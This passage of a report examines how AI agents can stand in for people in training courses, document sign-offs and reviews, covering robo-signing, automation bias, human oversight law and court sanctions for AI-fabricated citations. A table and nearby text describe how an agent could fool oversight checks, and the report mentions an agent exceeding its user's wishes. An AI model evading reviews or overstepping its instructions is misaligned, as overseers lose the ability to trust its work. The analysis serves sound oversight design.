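Employers will have to rely more on logs and searches than the audit firms did, because delegating training to an agent usually leaves no witness or message. At the audit firms, employees' tips exposed much of the cheating. An EY employee reported the software flaw in 2014, another reported the emailed answers in 2019, and two whistleblowers revealed the Dutch case. Investigators could then look for emails and text messages.

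Professional bodies have a similar problem with continuing education, the courses people must keep taking to keep a licence. The US standards for accountants' courses have long required webinar participants to answer at least three prompts per credit, at unpredictable times. This catches someone who has walked away, but an agent can wait for each prompt and click on it. ACCA's return to test centres protects only the exams people sit before they qualify, not the courses they take afterwards. Licensing boards could instead accept online courses as teaching and require a short supervised test every few years.

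### Records that a regulator would accept

A useful training record lets an outsider judge how much to trust it. For each person, it should show which version of the course they took, the rule on AI use at the time, the questions and answers, the pass mark, every attempt with its start and finish times, and whether anyone confirmed the test-taker's identity. "Passed online, unsupervised" is an honest entry, and an insurer or investigator can learn much more from it than from "trained". The employer should also log every change to a pass mark and who made it.

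Records about the programme as a whole matter just as much. They include the results of agent tests and retests, the searches of the logs, the suspicions that turned out to be wrong, and what the employer changed in response. A firm that has found and fixed some false records is more believable than one that reports none. The SEC required EY to keep, for seven years, the documents supporting its yearly certification of its controls. That is a reasonable period to copy if no other rule applies, though keeping everyone's keystrokes that long would be excessive.

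### What to do about a false record

Suppose the aircraft manufacturer learns in September that an agent took a worker's safety course in March. It should act in roughly this order:

1. Save the evidence, including the logs and the worker's own account of what happened. One KPMG partner deleted text messages after the firm had told staff to preserve documents, so the employer should make its own copies before announcing anything.
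2. Stop relying on the certificate the same day. The worker stays off tasks that require it, on full pay, and the employer marks the record as invalid without deleting it.
3. Retest her under supervision within a few days. If she passes, she can return to the work, and the new record carries the date of the new test.
4. Review the work she did between March and September.
5. Check everyone else who took the course, starting with her team.
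6. Tell the people who relied on the record.

If a rule requires workers to attend training, passing a retest doesn't replace attending, even for an expert. KPMG's American firm retested everyone who had been due to take the training the SEC had ordered, not just the people it had caught. This makes sense when an employer can't tell which records are false, and it avoids singling anyone out.

How much of the worker's output the employer should review depends on her retest result and on how much harm a mistake could cause. Suppose she did 400 jobs in the six months. If she passes easily and the jobs were low-risk, the employer might inspect 30 of them at random. Finding no faults would make it 95% confident that fewer than about one job in ten was faulty. That limit is far too high for bolts that hold a panel onto an aircraft. Lowering it to 1% would take about 300 inspections with no faults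 if the jobs were sampled from a much larger number, so with only 400 safety-critical jobs the employer should inspect them all. If she fails the retest, it should start with the jobs the course covered.

An employer may need to review past work by people who didn't do their own training, because a worker who doesn't know how to secure a panel may already have left one loose. The SEC didn't make EY re-examine the audits that its cheating staff had worked on, but an auditor who copied the answers to an ethics exam may still have audited competently. The SEC did make EY send the order to its public-company audit clients within ten business days.

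The audit firms did themselves most harm in how they handled disclosure. EY decided not to tell even the PCAOB until it understood the extent of the cheating and had "a credible plan", which took four more months. A regulator that has asked a direct question needs to know at once that the earlier answer was incomplete, even if the employer understandably wants the full story first and a lawyer may well recommend waiting. In a short first message, the employer can say that it has found one false record, has taken the worker off the relevant tasks, doesn't yet know of others, and will report again in two weeks. It should never write that it has "no indications" of a problem it hasn't looked for.

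Who else needs to know depends on who relied on the certificate. If another hospital accepted a nurse's training record under the NHS agreement, it should hear before giving her another shift. Clients and insurers may have a contractual right to know.

The employer can delay punishment until the dangerous work is safe. It might also announce a month in which anyone can admit to a false record, take the course properly and face no penalty. This is somewhat unfair to people who did the course honestly, and it wouldn't suit someone who had put lives at risk. But an employer that finds only one case in nine gains more from the other eight people coming forward than from making an example of the one it caught.

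## Making a sign-off show that someone looked

An employer that doubts a training record can retest the worker. Sign-offs were harder to check long before AI agents existed, because a reviewer who approves a sound document leaves the same record whether or not she reads it. Her attention matters only when the document contains a mistake, and by the time anyone finds the mistake, other people have usually acted on her approval.

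### Four hundred documents a day

Jeffrey Stephan led a team of 14 at GMAC Mortgage, a US company that collected payments on home loans and foreclosed when borrowers fell behind. In June 2010 a lawyer defending a homeowner in Maine questioned him under oath. According to the transcript, Maine District Court's *Oral deposition of Jeffrey D. Stephan* (2010), Stephan signed 6,000 to 8,000 documents a month. Some were affidavits, sworn statements that judges relied on to decide whether a foreclosure could go ahead. Stephan checked the borrower's name and the sums owed against a computer system, but didn't read every paragraph or check whether the exhibits were attached. He didn't appear before the notary who stamped the affidavits. As far as he knew, all this followed GMAC's procedures.

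Stephan estimated that an affidavit for a court judgment took him five to ten minutes. About 400 requests for documents of all kinds arrived each day, which would have taken 33 hours at five minutes each. An eight-hour day left him 72 seconds per document. The ABA Journal, a magazine for lawyers, used an earlier figure of 10,000 documents a month and put his time at 1.5 minutes each, but even at that pace he would have needed 250 hours a month.

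Stephan wasn't unusual. A manager at Chase, another large lender, testified in the *Deposition of Beth Ann Cottrell* that its managers together signed about 18,000 documents a month. People called this "robo-signing". The Congressional Research Service's *“Robo-Signing” and Other Alleged Documentation Problems in Judicial and Nonjudicial Foreclosure Processes* describes it as having a few people sign large numbers of affidavits and other legal documents. Many of the borrowers may have been behind on their loans, but a judge couldn't tell that from Stephan's signature.

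The discovery helped halt foreclosures in 23 states. HUD's *Federal Government and State Attorneys General Reach $25 Billion Agreement* (2012) describes the settlement that five companies, including GMAC's successor, reached in February 2012 with the federal government and 49 state attorneys general. The settlement set aside $1.5 billion for people who had lost their homes and created a monitor who could impose penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The $25 billion covered careless signatures and other abuses, such as deceptive offers to modify loans.

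### Denials in 1.2 seconds

Many US states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation, reported that doctors at Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers, signed off on such rejections without opening the patients' files. Cigna's software compared each patient's diagnosis with a list of the tests and procedures that the company accepted for it, and the doctors rejected the mismatches in batches. In two months of 2022 they denied more than 300,000 claims this way, at an average of 1.2 seconds each. One doctor denied 121,000 claims, which would have taken about 40 hours at that speed.

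Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and said the system existed to speed up payment for routine screenings. The former executive who built it said the list only identified claims that Cigna had a right to reject, and that having doctors review each one would be an administrative hassle. If so, Cigna could have argued for letting software reject claims openly. Instead, patients got letters with a doctor's signature, which suggested that a doctor had considered their case.

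Maryland's insurance regulator said the system, as ProPublica's reporter described it, raised "some red flags". One patient, himself a doctor, appealed over a $350 blood test and won, seven months after the test. Cigna had estimated that only 5% of people would appeal, so a company that judged these sign-offs by complaints would miss most of the mistakes.

### What agents add

GMAC and Cigna still needed a person to sign or click, but an agent can open, summarise, comment on and approve a document under the reviewer's name. It can also hide the clues that exposed Stephan and Cigna's doctors by spacing its approvals several minutes apart and leaving a sensible remark on each document.

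The agent may be approving another AI's work. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who has Claude review other people's proposed code changes on his behalf. He checks each review before it goes out. If he stopped, his colleagues might not notice, and if an agent had also written the code, it's possible that no person would have looked at it. An agent may well find more mistakes than a tired engineer would, but if the same model wrote and reviewed the code, it will probably miss some of the same mistakes in review that it missed while writing.

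In *AI in clinical documentation*, Castro (2026), a physician, imagines a hospital doctor signing a progress note that an AI mostly wrote. Castro wants hospitals to require documented human attestation and audit trails that show "meaningful engagement" before an AI's recommendation carries any authority. An audit trail would have exposed Cigna's doctors, who never opened the files, but it would be much less likely to expose a doctor whose agent opens every file, scrolls to the end and makes a minor edit.

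### Reviewers who trust the machine

A reviewer who does the work herself may still not look very hard if an AI has already reviewed the material. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output more than its accuracy justifies. A reviewer with this bias may accept wrong advice, or miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI, some of them deliberately wrong. The most experienced radiologists judged 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 46% when it was wrong. Accuracy among the least experienced fell from 80% to 20%.

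Training people about AI may not solve this. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate an AI's answers critically. Doctors who saw correct advice on all six cases scored 85% on average, and those who saw wrong advice on three of them scored 73%. Some of that gap may come from losing good advice rather than believing bad advice, because doctors with no advice might also have scored below 85%.

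The largest recent test involves programmers using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which can ask for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of these requests, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%. These rates don't prove that people had stopped reading, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of requests if only 1% were dangerous.

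To test whether people read requests before approving them, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research firm and gave them coding work in a test environment. At one point in each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of an ordinary request. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them but not what for. Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) rejected the command. An automated check, in which a second AI decides whether to block each action, caught 937 of the same commands (89%).

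| | Automated check blocked it | Automated check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Anthropic used this study to justify making the automated check the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so some may have read the command but not cared what happened to a test environment. People are probably more careful with their own files, but they would have to be far more careful to match 89%. The testers rejected about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. This could be due to fatigue, or to people who click without reading getting through more requests.

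Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval but 3% of its permission requests. That suggests people look harder at a few large decisions than at hundreds of small ones, although they can also reject a plan because they have changed their minds about what they want.

Handing these approvals to software is open delegation, since nobody later mistakes the software's approval for a person's. But the software can miss problems. An earlier version missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what its user wanted, and with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

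### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act is the best-known law that requires people to oversee AI. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because of its use, such as ranking job applicants, marking exams or watching for cheating during tests, or because it is part of a regulated product such as a medical device. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 weakened one of the duties below and postponed the other two.

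| Article | Who must act | Duty | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Companies that supply or use any AI system | Support the AI literacy of their staff | Since February 2025, in weaker form since July 2026 |
| 14 | Suppliers of high-risk systems | Design them so that people can oversee them effectively | 2 December 2027 for listed uses, 2 August 2028 for regulated products |
| 26 | Organisations that use high-risk systems | Assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support | The same dates as Article 14 |

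The postponement could keep some systems exempt long after the new dates. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary, a system already on the market before its date has to comply only if someone substantially modifies it afterwards. A hiring tool that goes on sale in November 2027 could stay outside these duties for years. High-risk systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 even if nobody modifies them. The amended text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), also lets the European Commission limit Article 14 for some regulated products where other EU law protects people at least as well.

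Article 4 used to require organisations to ensure that their staff had enough AI literacy. They now have to "support the development" of that literacy, but don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains in its preamble that strict duties didn't suit every organisation and especially burdened smaller ones. An employer could probably meet much of the new Article 4 by offering a good online course, even if some of its staff had an agent take it.

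Article 26 is more demanding. Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* reproduces its wording, under which organisations must assign oversight to "natural persons", meaning humans. Article 14 adds that these people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, override the system and stop it. The Act doesn't give a minimum share of errors that they must catch, so an organisation has to decide for itself what evidence to collect. For a system that ranks job applicants, convincing evidence would include:

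- the share of known bad rankings that the named overseers caught in a supervised test
- the wrong outputs they practised on in training, since a general course on AI wouldn't show that they can recognise this system's mistakes
- how often they overrode the system, and how often a manager reversed them
- how many rankings each person reviewed in a day, and how long a careful review takes.

The number of overrides means little on its own. If nobody overrode the system all year, it may have made no mistakes, or nobody may have been looking. The only way to tell which is to check whether reviewers override rankings known to be bad.

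### Whether people can do what the rules ask

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, concluded that people mostly can't do what rules like these ask of them. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he compared what 41 policies expected of human overseers with research on how people behave. He also argued that the policies make faulty algorithms look acceptable, because officials can point to the person in charge of checking them. Before an agency uses an algorithm, Green would make it justify that use and show evidence that its form of oversight works.

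Datoo, a legal technologist, similarly argues in the Law Society Gazette that a lawyer who signs AI-assisted work without time to question it is like a fuse, there to absorb the failure. But Datoo is more hopeful than Green, concluding that firms can design their work so that the lawyer has enough time, knowledge and authority to disagree.

Some evidence suggests that design helps. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested ways of making 199 people think before accepting an AI's suggestion, such as having them decide before seeing it. People followed wrong suggestions less often than when the AI only explained its suggestions, but they still followed some. They also disliked the most effective designs, which is a problem because users switch off checks they dislike. Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had at some point bypassed permission requests or told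 the software to stop asking about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer.

Green's criticism seems right about any rule that only requires someone to be there, since GMAC and Cigna both had someone there. An organisation can still try better design, and can use Green's own proposal to judge the result. If reviewers still catch only 14% of serious errors after a redesign, the organisation shouldn't count their approval as a safeguard, and may have to stop using AI for that decision.

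### Reasons, questions and second reviewers

An organisation can ask reviewers to write a reason for each approval, which Stephan could not have done 400 times a day. But people who repeatedly write similar reasons soon start pasting them. It probably works better to ask for reasons on a few randomly chosen documents, and to ask before the reviewer sees the AI's recommendation.

Another option is to ask the reviewer a question about the document, such as which bolt size appears on page four, like an attention check in a survey. But a reviewer could answer correctly by searching for the bolt size and reading nothing else, so the questions should be about whatever would make the document unsafe to approve.

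A second reviewer helps most if she notices different things from the first. In Anthropic's experiment, the automated check missed 116 dangerous commands. If the testers had been equally likely to notice any dangerous command, they would have rejected about 16 of these, but they rejected only six. Requiring both approvals would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. Reviewers who know that someone else is also checking may rely on each other. The second reviewer should therefore work without seeing the first one's decision, and preferably from different information. For instance, one could read the repair record while the other inspects the repair.

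### Three hundred approvals a day

A limit on volume is the cheapest of these designs, because it only takes multiplication. Suppose a manager approves 300 documents a day, and careful reviewers need five minutes for each:

**300 × 5 minutes = 1,500 minutes = 25 hours**

She can't have reviewed them all carefully. If she has six hours a day for reviewing and each document takes five minutes, she can review at most 72 a day. The organisation can find the five-minute figure by timing a few people who know the work and have no reason to hurry.

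This calculation can only rule out a full review, since someone who approves 72 documents a day may spend most of those six hours on her phone. The limit also needs to apply to her total across all systems, because 60 approvals in each of five systems add up to 300.

If the organisation can't afford more reviewers, it can change what the signature means. The manager could check 60 of the 300 documents, chosen at random, and sign a statement that she had done so. This promises less than "approved", but she can do what it promises. As with the retests of certificate holders, if she found no faults in the 60, she could be 95% confident that fewer than about 5% of documents like these are faulty.

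### Planting mistakes

A seeded error is a known mistake that an organisation places in material under review to check whether the reviewer is looking. Airports have done this for more than twenty years. Software on many X-ray machines adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a real passenger's bag. After the screener responds, or fails to, the software reveals that the threat was false. This lets the airport measure each screener's detection rate during ordinary work, without smuggling test items through.

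Planted threats also help because real ones are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers look for tools in simulated X-ray images of bags. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. A reviewer who has seen thousands of sound documents faces much the same problem, so planting a few mistakes may make her look harder as well as measure how hard she is looking.

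Good results on planted images don't guarantee security. In 2015 ABC News reported that undercover testers had carried mock explosives or banned weapons through US airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts, although the agency in charge had used projected images for years. But at least one of those failures happened during a pat-down, which projected images don't test. The screener missed a fake bomb taped to the tester's back.

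A few planted errors are enough to expose a reviewer who isn't looking. Someone who catches 14% of them, like Anthropic's testers, has a 98% chance of missing at least one of two. Showing that a reviewer is good takes longer. By the same calculation as for retests, catching 29 out of 29 shows, with 95% confidence, that a reviewer catches at least 90% of errors like the planted ones (0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047). If she misses one, she needs to catch 45 out of 46 to support the same claim. Showing that she catches at least 99% takes 299 without a miss, and few organisations will have the patience for that. If 2% of the documents contain a planted error and she reviews 72 documents a day, it takes about 20 working days for her to review 29 planted errors.

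The organisation should also count how many sound documents she rejects, since someone who rejected everything would catch all 29. The planted mistakes should resemble real ones, preferably mistakes that have already caused trouble, and their type and position should vary. Reviewers should know that the organisation plants mistakes, but not where.

Most importantly, a planted mistake must never take effect. Anthropic changed only the text that its testers saw, so approving the dangerous command did nothing. If a hospital planted a wrong dose in a real patient's record and the reviewer missed it, a nurse could follow the record and kill the patient. Hospitals should use invented patients, or software that withdraws the error before anyone else can see the record.

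### How an agent could pass

These checks were easier to trust when only a person could review the material. Airport screening still has that advantage because the screener sits at the machine among colleagues, but someone who approves documents on her own computer can hand the work to an agent.

| Check | How an agent could pass it | What would make that harder |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasons | It writes a different, specific reason for each document | Asking her to explain a recent approval in person |
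| Questions about the content | It finds the answers in the text | Asking about something that isn't in the file |
| Second reviewer | Both reviewers use the same agent | Having one of them review in a supervised room |
| Volume limit | It waits five minutes between approvals | Watching some of the reviewing |
| Seeded errors | It reads every line and reports what is wrong | Planting a mismatch between the document and the real object |

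Seeded errors hold up best, because an agent has to find the mistakes to pass. An agent that caught 89% of them would have only a 3% chance of catching 29 in a row, but one that caught 99% would have about a 75% chance. The result would then show how well the documents are reviewed, but not whether the person who signs them reviewed them. That may be good enough if the organisation only needs to catch mistakes, but it should record what the agent did and test the agent again after each new release.

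Some decisions need a person's own judgement, either because a law requires it or because the agent can't see what matters. In those cases the reviewer has to do part of the work away from the screen. At the aircraft manufacturer, the repair record for a panel might list four bolts. An agent can check that the record is complete and that the part numbers match. The manufacturer could test whether the inspector looks at the panel itself by giving her a training panel with three bolts and a record that lists four, and asking her to sign it off. She fails if she approves it from her desk, even if her agent read the record carefully.

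## Keeping a named person legally responsible

An inspector who approves a panel from her desk has still put her name on the record. Her employer may think that this is enough, because someone will have to answer for the panel if it comes loose. How far that is true depends on which legal rule applies to her. When people say that a task "cannot be delegated", they may mean any of three rules:

| Rule | May she hand over the work? | When is there a breach? | What if an agent does the work perfectly? |
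|---|---|---|---|
| Non-delegable duty | Yes, but she stays liable for it | When whoever does the work does it badly and causes harm | No breach |
| Duty of personal performance | No | As soon as someone or something else does the act | Still a breach |
| Statement of fact, such as "I have reviewed this" | Only if the statement stays true | When she makes a statement that is untrue | The statement is still false |

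Certifying tasks depend mostly on people doing the work themselves and making true statements. If an agent takes a nurse's test on dose calculation, the hospital loses its evidence that she can calculate doses, even if no patient is harmed. A non-delegable duty, by contrast, usually matters only after an injury, when it helps decide who pays.

### Staying liable for work that someone else does

The leading English case on non-delegable duties is the UK Supreme Court's *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013). A ten-year-old girl suffered a serious brain injury during a school swimming lesson in 2000. The council ran her school, but the swimming teacher and the lifeguard worked for a contractor. Someone who hires an independent contractor isn't normally liable for the contractor's negligence, but the court held that the council could be liable because it had a duty to see that whoever taught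 the lesson took reasonable care.

Lord Sumption called such duties exceptional. Leaving aside hazardous work and dangers on the highway, he found that they have five features:

1. The injured person is a patient or a child, or depends on the defendant's protection for some other reason, as prisoners do.
2. The two already had a relationship that put her in the defendant's care, and from which a court can infer a positive duty to protect her.
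3. She has no control over how the defendant carries out that duty.
4. The defendant has handed a third party an integral part of the duty, along with the control over her that goes with it.
5. The third party was negligent in doing that part, and not merely in some side matter.

A school is liable if a contractor teaches a swimming lesson carelessly, but not if a bus driver is careless and the school's only duty was to arrange the bus. English courts have also treated an employer's duty to provide a safe system of work as non-delegable since 1938. An employer without the technical skill to run a mine safely must appoint someone who has it, but remains liable if that person fails.

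American tax law similarly holds the person who must file a return responsible for the deadline, even if they hire someone else to file it. In *United States v. Boyle* (1985), the executor of a will had hired a lawyer to file the estate's tax return, given him all the records and asked several times about its progress. The lawyer's office left the deadline off its calendar, and the return was three months late. The US Supreme Court unanimously upheld a penalty of about $17,000, reasoning that nobody needs special training to find out a deadline and make sure it is met. According to the Journal of Accountancy's *Taxpayer lacks reasonable cause for CPA's failure to e-file his returns*, a taxpayer lost under the same rule after his accountant failed to file electronically. A taxpayer whose AI agent missed the deadline would probably have to pay the penalty too.

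The court made an exception for advice. A taxpayer who reasonably believes an accountant's mistaken advice that no return is due may escape the penalty, since most people can't spot such a mistake. It is much less clear that someone could rely on an AI in the same way, because the court was describing licensed professionals.

Before *Boyle*, a lower court had called the duty to file on time "personal and nondelegable". Yet Boyle could leave everything to his lawyer, so the duty did not require him to do the work himself. An employer that finds "nondelegable" in a rule should check whether the rule restricts who does the work or only who is liable for it.

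### What the UK taskforce concluded about AI

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts chaired by the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, clarifies how English law applies to new technology. On 7 July 2026, it published a statement on liability for harm caused by AI, according to Fountain Court Chambers' *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms* (2026).

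The taskforce concluded that nobody can be vicariously liable for an AI as such. Vicarious liability means being liable for another person's wrong, as employers often are for their employees, and an AI is not a legal person. But Burges Salmon's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong* explains that an employer can still be vicariously liable when an employee uses AI wrongfully.

Non-delegable duties also still apply. Deka Chambers' *You could be liable for not using AI* (2026) gives the taskforce's example of an NHS trust that uses another company's diagnostic tool. If a defect in the tool harms a patient, the trust can't escape liability by blaming the developer. According to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026), the trust is likely to be liable even if it wasn't negligent in allowing the tool.

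The trust may be able to recover some of the money. Mills & Reeve, another law firm, reports the taskforce's conclusion that an organisation held liable in this way can claim a contribution from whoever was really to blame, such as the tool's developer. English law allows this only if the developer is also liable for the same damage. According to Pinsent Masons, the taskforce thought a developer is more likely to be liable the more its system can do without human input. Contracts can also change who bears the loss. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* describes companies that build applications on other firms' models as a "squeezed middle", because they may be unable to pass liability on to their suppliers.

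The statement isn't binding law, though Mishcon de Reya expects courts to find it persuasive. It also leaves a problem unresolved with Lord Sumption's fifth feature, which requires a negligent third party. An AI can't be legally negligent if it isn't a person. A court might ask whether the tool performed worse than a careful human would have, or whether the developer was careless, and the two questions could have different answers.

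The statement's scope is a bigger limit for tasks meant to certify a person's competence or attention. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce describes it as covering "non-deliberate AI harms under English private law". A worker who has an agent take her course acts deliberately, and may harm nobody. To decide whether she is responsible, her employer will need to look at the course rules, her contract and whatever she declared at the end of the course.

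### Acts that the named person must do herself

Exam rules impose the clearest duties to do a task personally. In California, anyone who has an impersonator take a licensing exam for them commits a misdemeanour, even if every answer is correct. Legislators wrote the rule with human impersonators in mind, but it covers any conduct that subverts the exam, so it probably covers AI agents too.

Some US states have similar rules for health insurers. Since January 2025, California has allowed only a licensed doctor, or another health professional competent in the clinical issues, to deny care as medically unnecessary. Arizona has since required a medical director to review each such denial individually and use independent judgement. A doctor who rejected claims in batches, as Cigna's doctors reportedly did, would break Arizona's rule even if every rejection was correct. A doctor who had an agent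 open each file and write a sensible reason would also break it, though a regulator would find that harder to prove.

American lawyers have a comparable duty when they sign court papers. The leading case is the US Supreme Court's *Pavelic & LeFlore v. Marvel Entertainment Group* (1989). A lawyer had signed papers accusing the other side of forgery without investigating properly, and a trial judge imposed a $100,000 penalty, half of it on the lawyer's firm. The Supreme Court held that only the person who signed could be punished. The court wrote that a signer represents that "he personally has applied his own judgment" and can't delegate that judgment to a trusted subordinate or partner.

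Justice Marshall dissented, arguing that a lawyer might take more care if both he and his firm could be penalized for a mistake, and that firms facing penalties would monitor their lawyers better. The rule's drafters later adopted much the same view. Under the current text, which Counsel Stack reproduces, a court must normally hold the firm jointly responsible. The majority's account of what a signature means still stands, and judges now apply it to lawyers who file what an AI wrote.

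### Court filings drafted by AI

In *Lexos Media IP, LLC v. Overstock.com, Inc.* (2026), a lawsuit in the US District Court for the District of Kansas, five lawyers signed two briefs that contained made-up quotations and cited a case that didn't exist. One of them, Sandeep Seth, had asked ChatGPT to play the judge and write an order in his client's favour, with supporting cases. He checked none of the cases and didn't tell his colleagues that he had used AI.

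The judge found that all five had broken the rule, because by signing, a lawyer certifies having made a reasonable inquiry into the law. She fined Seth $5,000 and two others, who had never read the briefs, $3,000 each. Their firm banned AI, but that was no defence because the ban came with no training, enforcement or checking. A fourth lawyer had read the briefs but relied on his colleagues instead of checking the citations, which the judge called delegating a nondelegable duty.

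In *Lnu v. Blanche* (2026), the Ninth Circuit explained most clearly which part of the work a lawyer must do. Unlicensed law graduates wrote the briefs for an immigration case, and a lawyer, Mike Sethi, signed them. Two of the cited cases didn't exist. The judges did not object to AI itself. They held that the violation occurs when a lawyer signs and files a brief, not during research and drafting, and that whoever signs must have read the cited cases. Sethi admitted that he and his colleague William Rounds didn't normally check their writers' citations.

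Sethi first called the false citations typographical errors. Rounds told the court three times that AI "was not used", but conceded minutes later that it might have been. According to the ABA Journal's *Attorneys' lack of candor over AI errors leads to stricter sanctions*, the court fined each of them $2,500 and suspended them from practising before it for six months. The judges wrote that an honest correction might have earned a lighter penalty, as it did for the audit firms that cooperated with their regulator. They also found it unbelievable that Rounds could have known for a fact that nobody had used AI. A manager who certifies that a team used no AI takes the same risk.

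Other courts have reached similar results:

- In *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), a California appeal court fined a lawyer $10,000 for briefs "replete" with invented quotations, as McGuireWoods reports.
- The federal appeal court for the Fifth Circuit ordered a lawyer to pay $2,500 for an unchecked reply brief that AI had largely written (Bloomberg Law's *Lawyer to Pay $2,500 in Sanctions Over AI-Written Brief* (2026)).
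- The Tenth Circuit punished a lawyer who said she hadn't meant to mislead anyone, because her complete failure to check was reckless (Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Sanctions Lawyer Over AI-Hallucinated Errors*).
- The Sixth Circuit sanctioned two lawyers over more than 24 fake citations, among other misconduct (Sixth Circuit Appellate Blog's *Sixth Circuit Sanctions Attorneys for Fake Citations*).
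- Another California appeal court held in July 2026 that lawyers have a nondelegable duty to verify every authority personally, and imposed a $1,500 penalty (Daily Journal's *Another attorney sanctioned for failing to check AI-generated work* (2026)).

Courts discovered these breaches because the AI had made mistakes that anyone with a legal database could confirm. Even so, the opposing lawyers did not point out the false citations in both *Lnu* and *Noland*. If an AI cites only real cases and describes them correctly, nothing in the brief will show that the lawyer never read them. As models improve, lawyers will probably break the duty to read more often, and courts will find out less often.

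### When "I have reviewed this" is untrue

A false statement can be a crime, but usually only if the person knew it was false. Under US federal law, knowingly and wilfully making an important false statement in a matter before a federal agency is punishable by up to five years in prison. Perjury requires a person to declare something she doesn't believe, either under oath or "under penalty of perjury". Most workplace declarations involve neither an oath nor a federal agency, so an employee who falsely ticks "I took this course myself" is more likely to lose her job than to be prosecuted. State law can be broader. In New York, the sham safety school Valor pleaded guilty to offering a false instrument.

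Because of the knowledge requirement, criminal law may be weakest against the people who delegate most completely. A worker who reads "I completed this course myself" and then has her agent tick it knows that the statement is false, but one who simply tells her agent to "complete everything due today" may never learn that there was a declaration. Courts sometimes treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, but generally only when the person thought the fact highly probable and took steps to avoid confirming it. An employer can reduce this problem by telling staff in person, before the course opens, exactly what they will have to declare.

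English fraud law is wider in that a statement can count as false if the person making it knows that it might be untrue. Submitting the statement to a computer system counts as making it. But prosecutors must also prove dishonesty and an intention to gain money or property or to cause someone a loss, which will be difficult for a skipped ethics course.

The three rules therefore differ greatly in what must be proved about a person's state of mind. A hospital with a non-delegable duty can owe damages even if it was not careless. The Kansas judge asked whether a reasonable lawyer would have filed the briefs, so good faith was no excuse. A prosecutor in a perjury case has to prove what the signer believed.

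Vague wording helps people who sign carelessly. In *Bronston v. United States* (1973), the Supreme Court threw out a perjury conviction because the witness's answer was misleading but literally true. He had been asked whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account, and he replied that his company once had one. Someone who signs "I have reviewed this document" could argue that reading her agent's summary counted as review, but she would have much more trouble defending "I read all twelve pages" if she had read only the summary.

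### Whether an agent's click counts as hers

US lawmakers dealt with software that acts for people long before today's AI agents. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 and the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law that nearly every state has adopted, both refer to "electronic agents". These are programs that act without a person reviewing each action, such as a website that accepts orders overnight. Under the model law, two such programs can form a contract even if no human knew about it at the time. Under E-SIGN, a court can't refuse to enforce a contract just because an electronic agent helped make it, as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person the contract would bind.

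If an employee tells an agent to complete her course, including the declarations, a court would probably treat the agent's click as hers, because she chose the tool, gave it her login and wanted the result. The outcome is less certain if she only asked for a summary of a policy and the agent ticked "I agree" to reach the next page. A signature under these laws requires an intention to sign, and she could say that she had none. The employer's log wouldn't settle the matter, because it shows only that the box was ticked from her account.

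In *Business Guides* (1991), the US Supreme Court held that a client who signs a court paper has a personal, nondelegable responsibility for it, but didn't decide whether the signatures of a company's human agents counted as the company's own. Courts seem to have rarely had to decide so far the related question of whether a user has certified something when their AI agent ticks "I certify".

A click can legally bind her without making the statement true. If the box says "I agree to follow this policy", her agent can commit her to a promise she hasn't read, much as people agree to software terms without reading them. If it says "I have read this policy" and she hasn't, attributing the click to her only makes the false statement hers. E-SIGN also leaves in place legal requirements other than those for paper or handwritten signatures. A doctor who must use her own judgement on a denial still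 has to do so, even if her electronic signature is valid.

### Does liability keep anyone accountable?

Even when a named person is liable, an organisation may have reason to care whether that person or an agent did the work. Madeleine Clare Elish, who studies how people work with automated systems, gave the best-known reason in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that a human operator can similarly absorb the blame when an automated system fails, even if the operator had little control over it, which protects the system and the companies behind it. Her examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France flight 447.

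The usual reply is that liability deters carelessness and compensates victims. It does both, but often by holding different people liable. A seriously injured technician needs a defendant who can pay, usually the employer or its insurer. The majority in *Pavelic* accepted that a firm would normally have more money than the lawyer who signed. Non-delegable duties suit compensation well because they put the cost on the organisation that set up the work and don't require the victim to find out which employee or machine failed.

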